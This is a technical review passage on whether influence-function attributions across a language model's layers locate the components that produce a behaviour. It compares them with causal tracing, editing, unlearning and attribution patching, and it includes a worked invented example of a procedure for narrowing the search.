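Suppose a mislabelled example scores −1 in two layers and +5 in a third, while a clean example scores +0.5 in all three. The mislabelled example averages 1 and the clean one 0.5, because the +5 outweighs the two negative scores, which were correct. A researcher who removes the example with the lower average will therefore remove the clean one.

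Vitel and Chhabra tried two other ways of combining scores. Both rank the training examples separately for every layer and every validation example. The first method adds up the ranks, which stops very large scores from dominating. But an example near the bottom of half the lists and near the top of the other half still ends up in the middle. The second method, voting, gives $k$ votes to the lowest example on each list, $k-1$ to the next, and so on down to zero. It then removes the examples with the most votes. A high position on one list can't cancel the votes from another. With $k=1$, the mislabelled example above gets two votes and the clean one gets one, so the mislabelled one is removed first.

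The table gives Mistral's test accuracy with DataInf in per cent, averaged over the eight datasets.

| Source of scores | Averaging | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–7 | 74.9 | 78.8 |
| Layers 8–15 | 75.7 | 78.3 |
| Layers 16–23 | 72.1 | 77.6 |
| Layers 24–31 | 69.7 | 77.5 |
| Classification head | 69.8 | 77.1 |
| All layers | 73.6 | 78.2 |

For comparison, random removal gave 73.6 per cent, and removing every mislabelled example along with some clean ones gave 81.9 per cent. Voting improved the result in every row and reduced the gap between the best and worst from 6 points to less than 2. Much of the earlier layers' apparent advantage therefore came from averaging.

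The classification head gained 7.3 points, although its scores come from only one part of the network. Most of that gain must come from combining the validation examples differently, not the layers. Voting also ignores validation examples that the model got wrong, but this can't be the whole explanation, because adding up ranks ignores them too and gave 74.7 per cent for layers 8 to 15, slightly worse than averaging.

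Voting isn't always better. It usually lowered accuracy with cosine scores on Mistral, and it sometimes did so with TracIn on the other models.

These results also bear on the negative findings of Li and colleagues in 2024, who averaged influence over all layers. Vitel and Chhabra suggest that choosing better layers and combining them differently could have given better results. Their figures make this plausible, because with TracIn on all of Mistral's layers, averaging gave 70.2 per cent, worse than random removal, while voting gave 78.3 per cent. However, they did not repeat Li and colleagues' tests, so it is not known how much averaging explains the negative findings.

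### Which layers work for generated text?

Classifying short texts is quite different from writing an answer, so the best layers may differ too. Vitel and Chhabra ran a smaller test in which Qwen and Mistral learned to follow grammar and mathematics instructions. They judged each method, this time including EK-FAC, by whether it ranked training examples of the same kind as the query above the others.

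Performance generally peaked around layers 20 to 24, in models with 28 and 32 layers. The early layers did badly, and results usually dropped in the last layers. The peak was later than the best layers for finding mislabelled examples in the same two models. It varied with the model, the dataset and the influence method, so this range is only a rough guide.

Middle layers also did well in a method for choosing fine-tuning data. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) made small changes to the wording or format of validation examples without changing their content. When the method used gradients from all layers, these changes could greatly alter which training examples it selected. To find a single layer whose gradients were large but varied little between versions of an example, they scored each layer by its average gradient size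 minus 0.7 times this variation, after putting both on a common scale.

The chosen layer was always between 12 and 16 in LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and between 18 and 23 in Qwen3-4B, which has 36. Gu and colleagues used that layer's gradients to select 5 per cent of the training data, then fine-tuned each model on the selected data. LLaMA-2 averaged 47.2 per cent across five benchmarks and Qwen3 averaged 73.3. With LESS, an established selection method that uses gradients from all layers, the averages were 46.4 and 73.0. Averaging the best three or five layers instead of using one improved the results by at most 0.22 points.

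Gu and colleagues suggest that early layers respond more to vocabulary and syntax, and late layers to the format of the output. That would fit the results of Grosse and colleagues, who found the most influential texts for each third of their model and saw that wording mattered more for the bottom and top thirds than for the middle. But the benefit for the fine-tuned models was small, and Gu and colleagues compared individual layers across the depth of the network for only one benchmark and one model.

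### Using influence to rate the layers themselves

Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *LAYERIF*, used influence to rate layers instead of training examples. For each layer, they computed every training example's influence on validation loss through that layer alone, then added up the positive scores, which in their notation mark examples that increase the loss. They reasoned that a well-trained layer should respond little to any single example, so a high total indicates an undertrained layer. On this reading, the layer with the highest total isn't necessarily the one that contributes the most to the model's output.

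They applied the ratings to two engineering problems. The first was deciding how many small trainable modules, called experts, to add to each layer of Mistral 7B. The best allocation based on the ratings averaged 82.27 per cent over five tasks, compared with 80.97 per cent for the best existing allocation, a relative gain of 1.6 per cent.

The second problem was pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller. Askari and colleagues removed half of Mistral's weights, using the ratings to decide how many to remove from each layer. With SparseGPT, one of three pruning techniques they tried, accuracy was 0.9 per cent higher in relative terms than with AlphaPruning, an existing method for dividing the cuts among layers. But pruning every layer equally also did better than AlphaPruning, and using the ratings instead of equal pruning raised accuracy only from 60.45 to 60.61 per cent. Across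 several pruning levels, the ratings' advantage over OWL, another existing method, was not statistically significant.

The ratings also depend heavily on the influence method. Askari and colleagues compared the numbers of experts that TracIn and DataInf would assign to each layer. The correlation ranged from −0.69 to 0.44 over five datasets, so for some tasks the layers given more experts by one method tended to get fewer from the other. They concluded that methods without curvature, such as TracIn, fail to capture how well a layer is trained. Curvature can change how layers compare, but disagreement alone doesn't show which method is right, and they did not fine-tune a model with TracIn's allocations.

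### Useful gradients and essential layers

Askari and colleagues write that their method identifies the layers "most responsible" for performance on a task. They don't ablate or patch any layers, so their experiments don't test this claim. The same limit applies to all the comparisons of data selection, which measure how well a layer's gradients sort training examples, not what the layer does when the model runs.

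Vitel and Chhabra kept the embedding layer frozen during fine-tuning, so no training example could change it, and its true share of any example's influence was zero. They could still compute gradients for it. On Mistral, TracIn scores from the frozen embedding, combined by voting, gave an average accuracy of 77.6 per cent, 4 points above random removal. Gradients carry information about a wrong label back from the output through every layer, so they can help identify a mislabelled example even at a layer that fine-tuning did not change.

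By contrast, Mistral can't output a label for any of these tasks without its classification head. Yet when Vitel and Chhabra averaged the head's DataInf scores and removed the lowest-scoring examples, the retrained model did worse than after random removal.

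## Are the layers with high influence the ones that produce the behaviour?

They may be, but nobody appears to have tested this directly. Using an influence breakdown to look for a mechanism assumes that the weights a training text would change are also the ones that compute the answer when the model runs. Researchers have tested similar assumptions in work on editing, unlearning and memorised text, and have usually found a weak connection.

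### Why the two locations should overlap

A layer can receive influence only if changing its weights would change the answer. The final weights are the starting weights plus every gradient update, and training on another copy of a text would change them in roughly the same direction as similar texts did before. A layer with a large share of the influence in the final model is therefore a plausible place for the model to have stored what it learned from those texts.

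Influence and activation patching even share part of their arithmetic. Take one weight matrix, with one token position in the query and one in the training text. As before, $a$ is the matrix's input and $d$ is the gradient at its output, here with the subscript $q$ for the query and $z$ for the training text. Ignoring curvature, the matrix's share of the influence is

$$(d_q \cdot d_z)\,(a_q \cdot a_z)$$

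Patching replaces the matrix's output $s$ with its output $s'$ from another run. Running the model again for every component is slow, so many circuit-finding methods estimate the effect from a gradient instead. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, compares several versions of this shortcut. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$d_q \cdot (s' - s)$$

Both expressions are zero if $d_q$ is zero. Otherwise, influence depends on whether the training text gives the matrix a similar input and pushes its output in a helpful direction, while patching depends on how much the output differs between the two runs.

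### How they can come apart

A layer can be essential to a behaviour even if further training would barely change it. An attention head uses a softmax to turn its scores for earlier positions into weights that add up to 1. If a position has weight $p$, the weight changes with its score at rate $p(1-p)$. That rate is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. A head that attends almost entirely to the right token therefore passes very little gradient to the matrices that determine its scores, even if removing the head would make the model's answer wrong.

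Curvature adds to the problem because the influence formula divides by it, and curvature is large in directions that affect the model's predictions on many texts. If two components have equal gradients, the one the model uses everywhere will get a smaller share of the influence than the one it rarely uses. This is reasonable when estimating how training would change the model, but it makes general-purpose components harder to find using influence.

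Layers can also substitute for one another. Suppose the score for an answer is the larger of two layers' contributions, 5 and 4.9. The gradient passes only through the first layer, so that layer gets all the influence, but removing it lowers the score by just 0.1 because the second layer's contribution becomes the score. Removing only the second layer changes nothing, and removing both lowers the score by 5. Similarly, within an attention head, if two positions hold the same information and one is removed, the softmax moves its weight to the other. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and alters the gradient calculation to approximate the effect of removing several inputs together.

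Finally, the model's answer can be sensitive to a weight it doesn't use. Let the score be $w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2$, with weights 2 and 0 and inputs 1 and 3. The first weight contributes 2 to the score and the second contributes nothing. The gradient for each weight is its input, so a training text with the same inputs has an influence of 1 through the first weight and 9 through the second, if the curvature is 1 for both. Ninety per cent of the influence is then through a weight that could be deleted without changing the score. If the rest of the data had the same inputs too, the curvatures would be 1 and 9, and half of the influence would still be through the unused weight.

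### Causal tracing and editing

The best-known evidence about where models keep facts comes from causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced with ROME in 2022. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject so that the model can no longer identify it, then restores the original activity at one token and a few adjacent layers. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and noise cuts this to 0.001. If restoring the activity at some location brings the probability back, that location carries information about the fact. Meng and colleagues located facts mainly in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject.

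The mismatch between the causal tracing results and the upper-layer influence that Grosse and colleagues found for simple facts may not mean much. The two teams used different models and prompts. Their methods also differ, since causal tracing looks for the strongest effect at any token, whereas a layer's share of influence adds up contributions from the whole training text.

For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, Hase and colleagues measured the causal tracing effect at each layer, restoring five layers at a time. They then used ROME to make the model give a false answer, editing one layer at a time at nine depths. They measured editing success as the rise in the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If editing worked best where the model stored the fact, the tracing effect and editing success should have risen together. At layer 6, ROME's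 usual choice for GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

One weakness of this test is that ROME almost always succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most with an artificial task that closely copied causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the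 model give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one depth may override what other layers contribute. Influence is closer to editing than to tracing because it also concerns the effect of changing weights. The result is therefore a direct reason not to assume that layer shares show where the model computes a fact. This evidence isn't decisive, since ROME makes a large change designed to produce one particular answer, while an influence score describes the effect of a small step along a training gradient.

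### Tests with a known location

Tracing results can't show whether a localisation method is right, because nobody knows where a pretrained model stores a fact. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and taught each one to a separate copy of a model trained on older data. They updated only the output weights of a random 1 or 0.1 per cent of the MLP neurons, then tested whether five localisation methods could find those neurons.

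All five methods did far better than chance. The best, Hard Concrete, learns a mask that keeps as few neurons as possible while preserving the text. When 0.1 per cent of the neurons held the definition and the method could select 0.5 per cent, it found more than 80 per cent of the neurons holding the definition in three of the four models.

In a second test, they switched off the neurons that each method identified as responsible for a passage memorised in pretraining. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in GPT-2 XL's accuracy at reciting that passage and other memorised passages when 0.5 per cent of the neurons in each layer except the lowest were switched off.

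| Method | Target passage | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Slimming (learned mask) | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Hard Concrete (learned mask) | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Removing neurons one at a time | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Strongest activations | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients is the method here that most resembles influence. It averages a neuron's gradient as the neuron's activity rises from zero to its normal level. It found neurons that mattered and did the least damage to other passages, but it missed much of what the learned masks found. Chang and colleagues think the masks did better because they consider many neurons together. The modest result for removing neurons one at a time supports this, since the neurons' separate effects did not predict their joint effect. An influence breakdown also adds up separate effects.

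They also compared removing a few neurons from each of 47 layers with removing the same total number from a single layer. Spreading the removals erased the passage much more effectively. The only exception was the lowest layer they tested, where removing neurons also badly damaged the other passages. Memorised text was therefore distributed over many layers, and attributing it to any single layer would have been wrong.

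### Removing what a model has learned

Unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, offers a further test. If knowledge sits in certain weights, changing those weights should remove it with less harm to everything else. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters facts about fictitious authors. They confined some of the facts to a random 10 per cent of the MLP neurons' output weights, then tried to remove those facts by changing either the same weights or a different random 10 per cent.

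Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between changing the right weights and changing the wrong ones. With the unlearning method NPO, for instance, Llama 3.1 scored 0.619 for the balance between forgetting and retention when they changed the right weights, and 0.625 when they changed the wrong ones. The same held for the other three methods and for the other model. Even when they trained each MLP layer to reproduce the outputs it gave before the model learned the facts, changing the wrong weights worked about as well.

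Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view of localisation in *LACUNA*. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and restricted training on each group of people to its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then checked whether unlearning methods changed the weights storing the details more than the other weights. They measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen storing weight ranks above a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance.

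SimNPO, the best existing method, scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. It follows the gradient of an unlearning objective through the whole model, and it suppressed the addresses almost completely. Gradient steps can thus remove a behaviour even when they are barely concentrated in the weights that store it. This is some evidence against the idea that gradients on a text indicate where the model stores it, although many steps on an unlearning objective differ from a single training gradient.

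Boglioni and colleagues also tried restricting the changes to the correct weights. This version scored 0.915, and fewer of the addresses came back when they fine-tuned the model on other people's details. But it was no more resistant than SimNPO for numerical details such as phone numbers. It also used a different unlearning objective, so location may not explain the whole difference. Lee and colleagues' test is cleaner because they changed only the location, but their main scores measure forgetting and retention, not whether the knowledge returns. Both findings could be true if changing other weights can hide a fact that the original weights still contain. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, also pursue the idea that identifying the mechanism behind a capability can make editing and unlearning more precise.

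In all three tests with known locations, the researchers scattered the chosen weights at random across the layers, so the tests show whether a method finds the right weights but hardly test whether it finds the right layer. Chang and colleagues used each method to select a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer. The methods found fewer of the right neurons when they ranked neurons from all layers in a single list.

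### Gradients on memorised paragraphs

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) compared the 12 layers of GPT-Neo 125M, a small model. They found 442 paragraphs that the model could continue exactly for 50 tokens after reading the first 50. They then compared the largest gradient in each component of each layer for these paragraphs and for 12,422 paragraphs the model could not recite.

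The measurement Stoehr and colleagues used is close to a special case of influence. If the query and the training text are the same paragraph and curvature is ignored, each layer's share of the influence is the squared length of its gradient. Stoehr and colleagues took the largest entry of the gradient instead of its length, but both measure how sensitive the paragraph's likelihood is to changes in each layer's weights.

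Memorised paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, as expected when the model already predicts them well, but those gradients were more concentrated in the lower layers. To isolate memorisation, Stoehr and colleagues then used an objective that makes a memorised paragraph less likely while keeping the model's predictions for other paragraphs the same. An attention head in the second layer stood out. It attends mainly to rare words, and its attention has a correlation of −0.97 with token frequency. They suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest.

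The researchers tested the location by making the model unlearn memorised paragraphs. Changing only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients erased these paragraphs better than changing all the weights, and did less damage to other paragraphs. Changing a random 0.1 per cent failed. This shows that the high-gradient weights are a good place to intervene, but the test is partly circular. The researchers chose the weights where the unlearning objective was steepest and then optimised that same objective, so those weights had an advantage whether or not they stored the paragraph.

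Stoehr and colleagues also used activation patching, so their study comes closest to comparing influence with patching. They changed the one word in each paragraph whose replacement most disrupted the recitation, then swapped activations at that position between the changed and unchanged versions. They report that patching pointed to different components from the ones they had localised, but they also write that their different methods pointed to similar components and mechanisms. They studied one small model and left curvature out of the calculation, so their results can't settle the question.

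### Influence over a whole training run

Ordinary influence functions describe the end of training, when the model may have long since built the mechanism of interest. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, instead add up influence over the entire run. If $\theta_s$ is the parameter setting at step $s$, the final output is

$$f(\theta_N) = f(\theta_0) + \sum_{s=0}^{N-1} \bar{g}_s \cdot (\theta_{s+1} - \theta_s)$$

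Here $\bar{g}_s$ is the gradient of the output, averaged along the straight line between one parameter setting and the next. The equation is exact, and each term is a sum over individual parameters, so splitting it by layer doesn't require inverting a curvature matrix. Each update also splits into parts due to individual training examples and a part due to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

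The results partly support the link between influence and function. In a small image network, Eichin and colleagues kept the weights with the most influence over the training run and set the rest to zero, leaving the output layer intact. With 70 to 99 per cent of the weights removed, the network did about as well as one pruned by an established method that retrains after every round of pruning, and its outputs were closer to the original network's than those of the other pruned network.

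The second experiment by Eichin and colleagues shows that a layer's influence at the end of training can be misleading. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It memorised the training examples by about step 800 but did not answer all the test examples correctly until step 1,939. The influence of its attention and MLP layers rose while it was learning the general method and then declined, while the influence of the embedding layer kept growing slightly. A researcher who looked only at the last steps would have seen the attention and MLP layers losing importance. Eichin and colleagues then copied the trained attention layer and the first MLP matrix into a new model with otherwise random weights. The new model learned to generalise within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. Copying the attention layer alone had a similar effect.

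So the middle layers contained much of what the model needed, although their influence had already fallen. The transplant shows that these layers make the task quick to learn, but it doesn't show what each layer contributes to a given answer.

In the language model EuroLLM-1.7B, most of the early progress came from MLP layers. After about step 60,000, attention layers and the lower and middle parts of the network became relatively more influential. A layer profile taken from one checkpoint would miss this shift. Eichin and colleagues state that their framework isn't designed to give causal explanations, and they leave open whether it can identify circuits.

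### Several circuits for one behaviour

The question of which layers produce a behaviour may not have a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this in networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for every possible explanation to be listed. In every case, several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour. One circuit could also have more than one valid interpretation.

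Larger models show the same ambiguity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures carrying out the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that seemed to explain how pretrained models answered questions, and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Ablating neurons by setting them to zero also gave completely different results from ablating the same neurons by replacing their activity with activity from other inputs. Influence that doesn't match one circuit might therefore still match another, or the same circuit tested with a different kind of ablation.

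What looks like one behaviour may also involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided tasks into variants and found a circuit for each. A circuit found on one variant also explained the other in fewer than half of the pairs tested. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B had to track which items belonged together. The circuits for neighbouring positions in the list shared 60 to 76 per cent of their combined connections, but those for the first and eighth positions shared 41 per cent. Averaging influence over many queries could blend such mechanisms into a profile that fits none of them.

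At the level of whole layers, the problem is the opposite, because circuits for unrelated tasks look too similar. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits built from large components consisted mostly of the same MLP layers whatever the task. Circuits built from single neurons differed between tasks, but they also differed between examples of the same task. Influence and patching could therefore pick out the same layers simply because those layers contain MLPs that the model uses for nearly everything.

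### Comparing influence with patching

No published study appears to compute both influence and patching effects by layer for the same queries. Chen and colleagues, who trace individual attention heads to training data, don't need this comparison because they choose each head beforehand based on its behaviour.

The comparison is feasible on an open model with public training data, such as Pythia or OLMo. It would need a few hundred varied queries, including facts, memorised quotations, repeated patterns and translations, each paired with a second prompt that changes only the detail that determines the answer. The researchers would compute layer shares for the most influential training texts, separately for attention and MLP weights and at several damping values. They would then patch each layer's attention and MLP outputs between the two prompts, in both directions, and repeat this for groups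 of layers to detect layers that compensate for one another.

A simple correlation between the two sets of results could be misleading. If layer 10 had the largest share of influence and the largest patching effect for every query, the correlation would be high even if the two methods gave different results for how the queries differ. The researchers should therefore subtract each layer's average over all queries before comparing. They could also compare each query's influence profile with another query's patching results. If influence locates the computation behind a particular answer, each profile should match its own query's patching results better than another query's.

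A second part of the experiment would provide the layer-level test that existing benchmarks lack. The researchers would teach the model new facts by training only one layer, repeat this at different depths, and check whether each method identifies the trained layer. For patching, they would need to replace that layer's own output rather than the residual stream, because the residual stream carries the fact through every later layer.

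Disagreements would also be informative. If a layer has a strong patching effect but little influence, it probably does something the model has already learned thoroughly. High influence with no patching effect could mean that the layer is a backup or that it is unused capacity. Patching other layers at the same time would help to distinguish these, since a backup should matter once the layers it duplicates are disabled.

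## How could a breakdown narrow the search for components?

An influence breakdown points to layers of a model and positions in a training text, whereas a circuit consists of particular attention heads and neurons. Getting from one to the other takes several steps, and no published study appears to have carried out all of them. The procedure described here combines steps that researchers have used separately, and its worked example is invented.

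### Choosing a query and a control

Suppose a model has 48 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 16,384 MLP neurons, which makes 787,968 components. A researcher wants to know which of them combine comparisons. The query is "Mary is taller than Sue, and Sue is taller than Jane. The tallest is", and the model completes it with "Mary".

Many training texts will influence this answer without involving comparisons, some of them only by helping the model repeat a name. The researcher therefore needs a control query that matches the first except for the step of interest, such as "Mary is the tallest, Sue is shorter, and Jane is shorter. The tallest is". The names and the answer are the same, but the control states the answer outright.

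Stoehr and colleagues used this kind of contrast in their study of memorised paragraphs. Among 600 groups of weights, 50 in each of 12 layers, the value matrix of one attention head stood out. The researchers did not search the training data, so their study covers only part of the procedure.

Using a control can also hide components that both queries share. For example, both may rely on a head that copies the chosen name into the answer. Subtracting the control hides this head, although the circuit can't work without it. The researcher can use the comparison to find what is distinctive about the query, but will need patching to find the rest of the circuit.

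### From 48 layers to 60 components

The researcher scans the training data, sets aside sequences whose influence comes from only a few tokens, and keeps the 200 most influential of the rest for each query. The calculation has to include the attention weights, which the 2023 study left out. With 512 tokens per sequence, each breakdown has 48 × 512 = 24,576 cells, and the 400 breakdowns have about 9.8 million in total.

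A single sequence would not be enough, because each one has little effect. In their 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues rarely found a score above 0.1, which corresponds to a rise of about 10 per cent in the probability of the completion. Even 200 sequences out of 10 million, or 0.002 per cent, give an incomplete picture. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the positive influence, depending on the query.

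Next, the researcher divides each breakdown by its total, so that the strongest sequences don't dominate, and adds up the cells in each layer. Averaging over sequences gives one layer profile for the query and one for the control. Suppose layer 45 holds 5 per cent of the influence in both profiles, while layers 21 to 24 each hold 4 per cent for the query and 2.5 per cent for the control. The researcher rules out layer 45, even though no other layer holds more influence, and keeps layers 21 to 24 because their shares are larger for the query than for the control.

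Some differences will arise by chance. If each layer had a 5 per cent chance of passing by accident, two or three of the 48 would pass. To set a stricter threshold, the researcher can shuffle the labels "query" and "control" among the 400 sequences many times and record the largest difference each time. A real difference should exceed nearly all of these recorded differences.

The four remaining layers contain 65,664 components, a twelfth of the original number. Each sequence still has 2,048 cells in these layers, so the researcher picks out the ten token positions with the most influence. These positions suggest what the components respond to, but they don't eliminate any components, because every component operates at every position. If most of the positions come just before a name that completes a comparison, the components may keep track of who ranks highest. If most come before names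 in ordinary lists, the model may only be learning which names are common.

Editing the training texts can help decide between these explanations. The researcher could replace "taller than" with "next to" and compute the influence again, much as Grosse and colleagues did with their sentences about Astrobia. If the score hardly changes, the comparison contributed little to it. Each edited text needs only one new gradient.

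The researcher then divides the influence in the four layers among their components. A neuron's share comes from its row in the first MLP matrix and its column in the second, and a head's share comes from its own attention matrices. EK-FAC links the weights of different neurons within a matrix, so this division is ambiguous in the same way as the one between interacting layers. Chen and colleagues restrict influence to a single component and test the result by changing the training data, but they choose the component in advance. Suppose the researcher instead keeps the 60 components whose influence exceeds the control by the most.

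### Matching the training text to the query

Token shares refer to positions in the training text, but patching changes activity at positions in the query. The same word may play different roles in the two texts. In the earlier example about the first President, the heatmap highlights "President" in the training text, but in the query the model predicts "George" from the word "was". A researcher who patched the query at "President" would test the wrong position.

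The influence formula can connect the two texts directly. The query gradient is also a sum over token positions, so each cell of the breakdown splits further. If $u$ runs over positions in the query and $t$ over positions in the training text,

$$\text{influence}(z) \approx \sum_{\ell}\sum_{u}\sum_{t} q_{\ell,u}^{\top}\left(G_\ell + \lambda_\ell I\right)^{-1} r_{\ell,t}$$

The query about Mary has 16 tokens if every word and punctuation mark counts as one. With four layers and ten training positions, there are 4 × 16 × 10 = 640 terms per sequence. A large term might pair the end of a comparison in the training text with the second "Sue" in the query. That would be a reason to patch at that token.

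The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records what each of the 60 components does at the paired positions. To pass, a neuron should be active at both positions, and a head should attend to words with the same role in both texts, such as the name of the taller person. Suppose 24 components pass. Similar activity is weak evidence, because a neuron that responds to any full stop would pass if both positions were full stops.

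To combine results from many texts, the researcher has to line up positions by role, since the thirtieth token plays a different role in each text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) does this for prompts by labelling spans of words. In sentences about how long something lasted, for example, "war" and "Black Plague" both get the label "subject", although one is a single word and the other is two.

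They also showed that ignoring positions can distort a ranking. They scored the connections between components of GPT-2 small twice, once letting positive and negative scores at different positions cancel and once using absolute values. The two lists of the top 1 per cent of connections differed by 17.1 per cent, whereas lists from different subsets of the data, scored the same way, differed by only 3.9 per cent.

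If the pairing is unclear, the search could reasonably start at the position from which the model predicts its answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found 64 to 74 per cent of the attribution there when models continued a repeated sequence, with at least a quarter elsewhere.

### Testing the candidates

For patching, the researcher needs a second prompt of the same length with a different answer, such as "Jane is taller than Sue, and Sue is taller than Mary. The tallest is". If a component matters, copying its activity from the run on this prompt into the original run should shift the answer from "Mary" towards "Jane". Suppose seven of the 24 components have this effect over 100 pairs of prompts with different names.

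In both of these prompts, however, the tallest person is also named first, so a head that only copied the first name would pass the test. The researcher can check for this by reordering the sentences, as in "Sue is taller than Jane, and Mary is taller than Sue", where Sue is named first but Mary is tallest. Suppose four components still matter after this check.

| Step | Components left | How it could mislead |
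|---|---|---|
| Start | 787,968 | |
| Keep layers that exceed the control | 65,664 | Drops layers that both queries need |
| Keep components with the most excess influence | 60 | Drops components that further training would barely change |
| Compare activity in both texts | 24 | Similar wording can produce similar activity |
| Patch | 7 | The prompts may allow a shortcut |
| Patch with reordered sentences | 4 | Backup components may hide others |

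Influence and causal role can differ, so the researcher needs to check whether the breakdown helped by also patching 24 random components from the same four layers and 24 from the other layers. If just as many of these change the answer, influence did not narrow the search.

The procedure may also have discarded an important component. To estimate this risk, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in AtP\*, patch random groups of the discarded components and compare the results with and without each component in the group. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect they could have missed.

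Retraining tests whether the influential texts helped to build these components. The researcher could continue training from an early checkpoint three times, once with the texts that chain comparisons, once without them, and once with the same number of random texts removed instead. Removing only the top few sequences would probably have too small an effect to measure. The test should measure both whether the model answers correctly and how much its answers depend on the four components, because a model trained without these texts might learn to give the same answers through a different mechanism.

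### Attribution patching

A researcher who only wants to find the components can skip the training data and use attribution patching, the gradient shortcut to patching described earlier. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a component scores highly only if its activity differs between the two prompts and the model's prediction is sensitive to that difference.

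The method scores every component at once, using one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the original. Ordinary patching requires a separate run for each component on each example (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). Patching each token position separately multiplies the number of runs. Kramár and colleagues counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B.

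The invented example allows a rough comparison of the compute required. The estimate counts the tokens the model processes, treats a backward pass as twice the work of a forward pass, and uses 100 pairs of 16-token prompts. It assumes that 200 queries share an influence scan of 10 million sequences.

| Method | Tokens processed per query |
|---|---|
| Patching every component | 1.26 billion |
| Influence scan | 77 million |
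| Attribution patching | 6,400 |

The scan takes about 12,000 times as much compute as attribution patching, even before counting the control query and the curvature estimate. A scan used for only one query would process about 15 billion tokens, more than patching every component would.

Attribution patching also has a better record of finding components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* to score connections between components, then compared the results with circuits that researchers had already worked out. On two of three tasks, it recovered these circuits better than ACDC, a slower method based on real patching. On the third, ACDC did better with one of its two settings.

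The scores are approximate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained 27 per cent of the variation in the true patching effects. Syed and colleagues therefore recommend running attribution patching first, then ACDC on the remaining connections. Kramár and colleagues check the highest-scoring components by patching them. This check exposes components with misleadingly high scores, but it misses important ones that scored too low to be tested.

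They found two common reasons for such misses. One is that a head's gradient is near zero when it already attends almost entirely to one token. They solved most of this problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for later steps. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes another remedy, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

The other reason is that opposing effects can cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the answer's score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, for a net effect of 1. If the approximation overstates the negative effect by a quarter, the estimate is 5 − 5 = 0. Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the results, which requires an extra backward pass for each layer.

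Influence scores can have similar errors. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that, in small transformers trained to reverse or sort sequences, gradient methods can systematically miss components responsible for generalisation. Comparing the two methods will not reveal a component that both miss.

### Self-influence in a name-completion task

In *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*, Zhang, Hu and Wang (2025) made the closest published attempt to combine circuits with influence. They worked in the opposite direction, using attribution patching to find a circuit and then computing a form of influence inside it. They studied GPT-2 on sentences such as "Then, Christina and Amy went to the restaurant. Amy gave a ring to", where the right completion is "Christina".

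Their measure is self-influence, which uses the same text as both the training text and the query. For the circuit's parameters in layer $\ell$, it is

$$\text{self-influence}_\ell(x) = g_\ell(x)^{\top} H_\ell^{-1}\, g_\ell(x)$$

where $g_\ell(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, here a token in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues put a minus sign in front, but their published scores are positive. The measure estimates how much training on $x$ would improve the model's prediction of $x$ itself. Other researchers have used self-influence to measure memorisation.

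Self-influence involves only one text, so unlike ordinary influence, it can't identify the training texts that affect an answer. A high score means that the model could still learn a lot from the text, not that the text is important to the model's reasoning.

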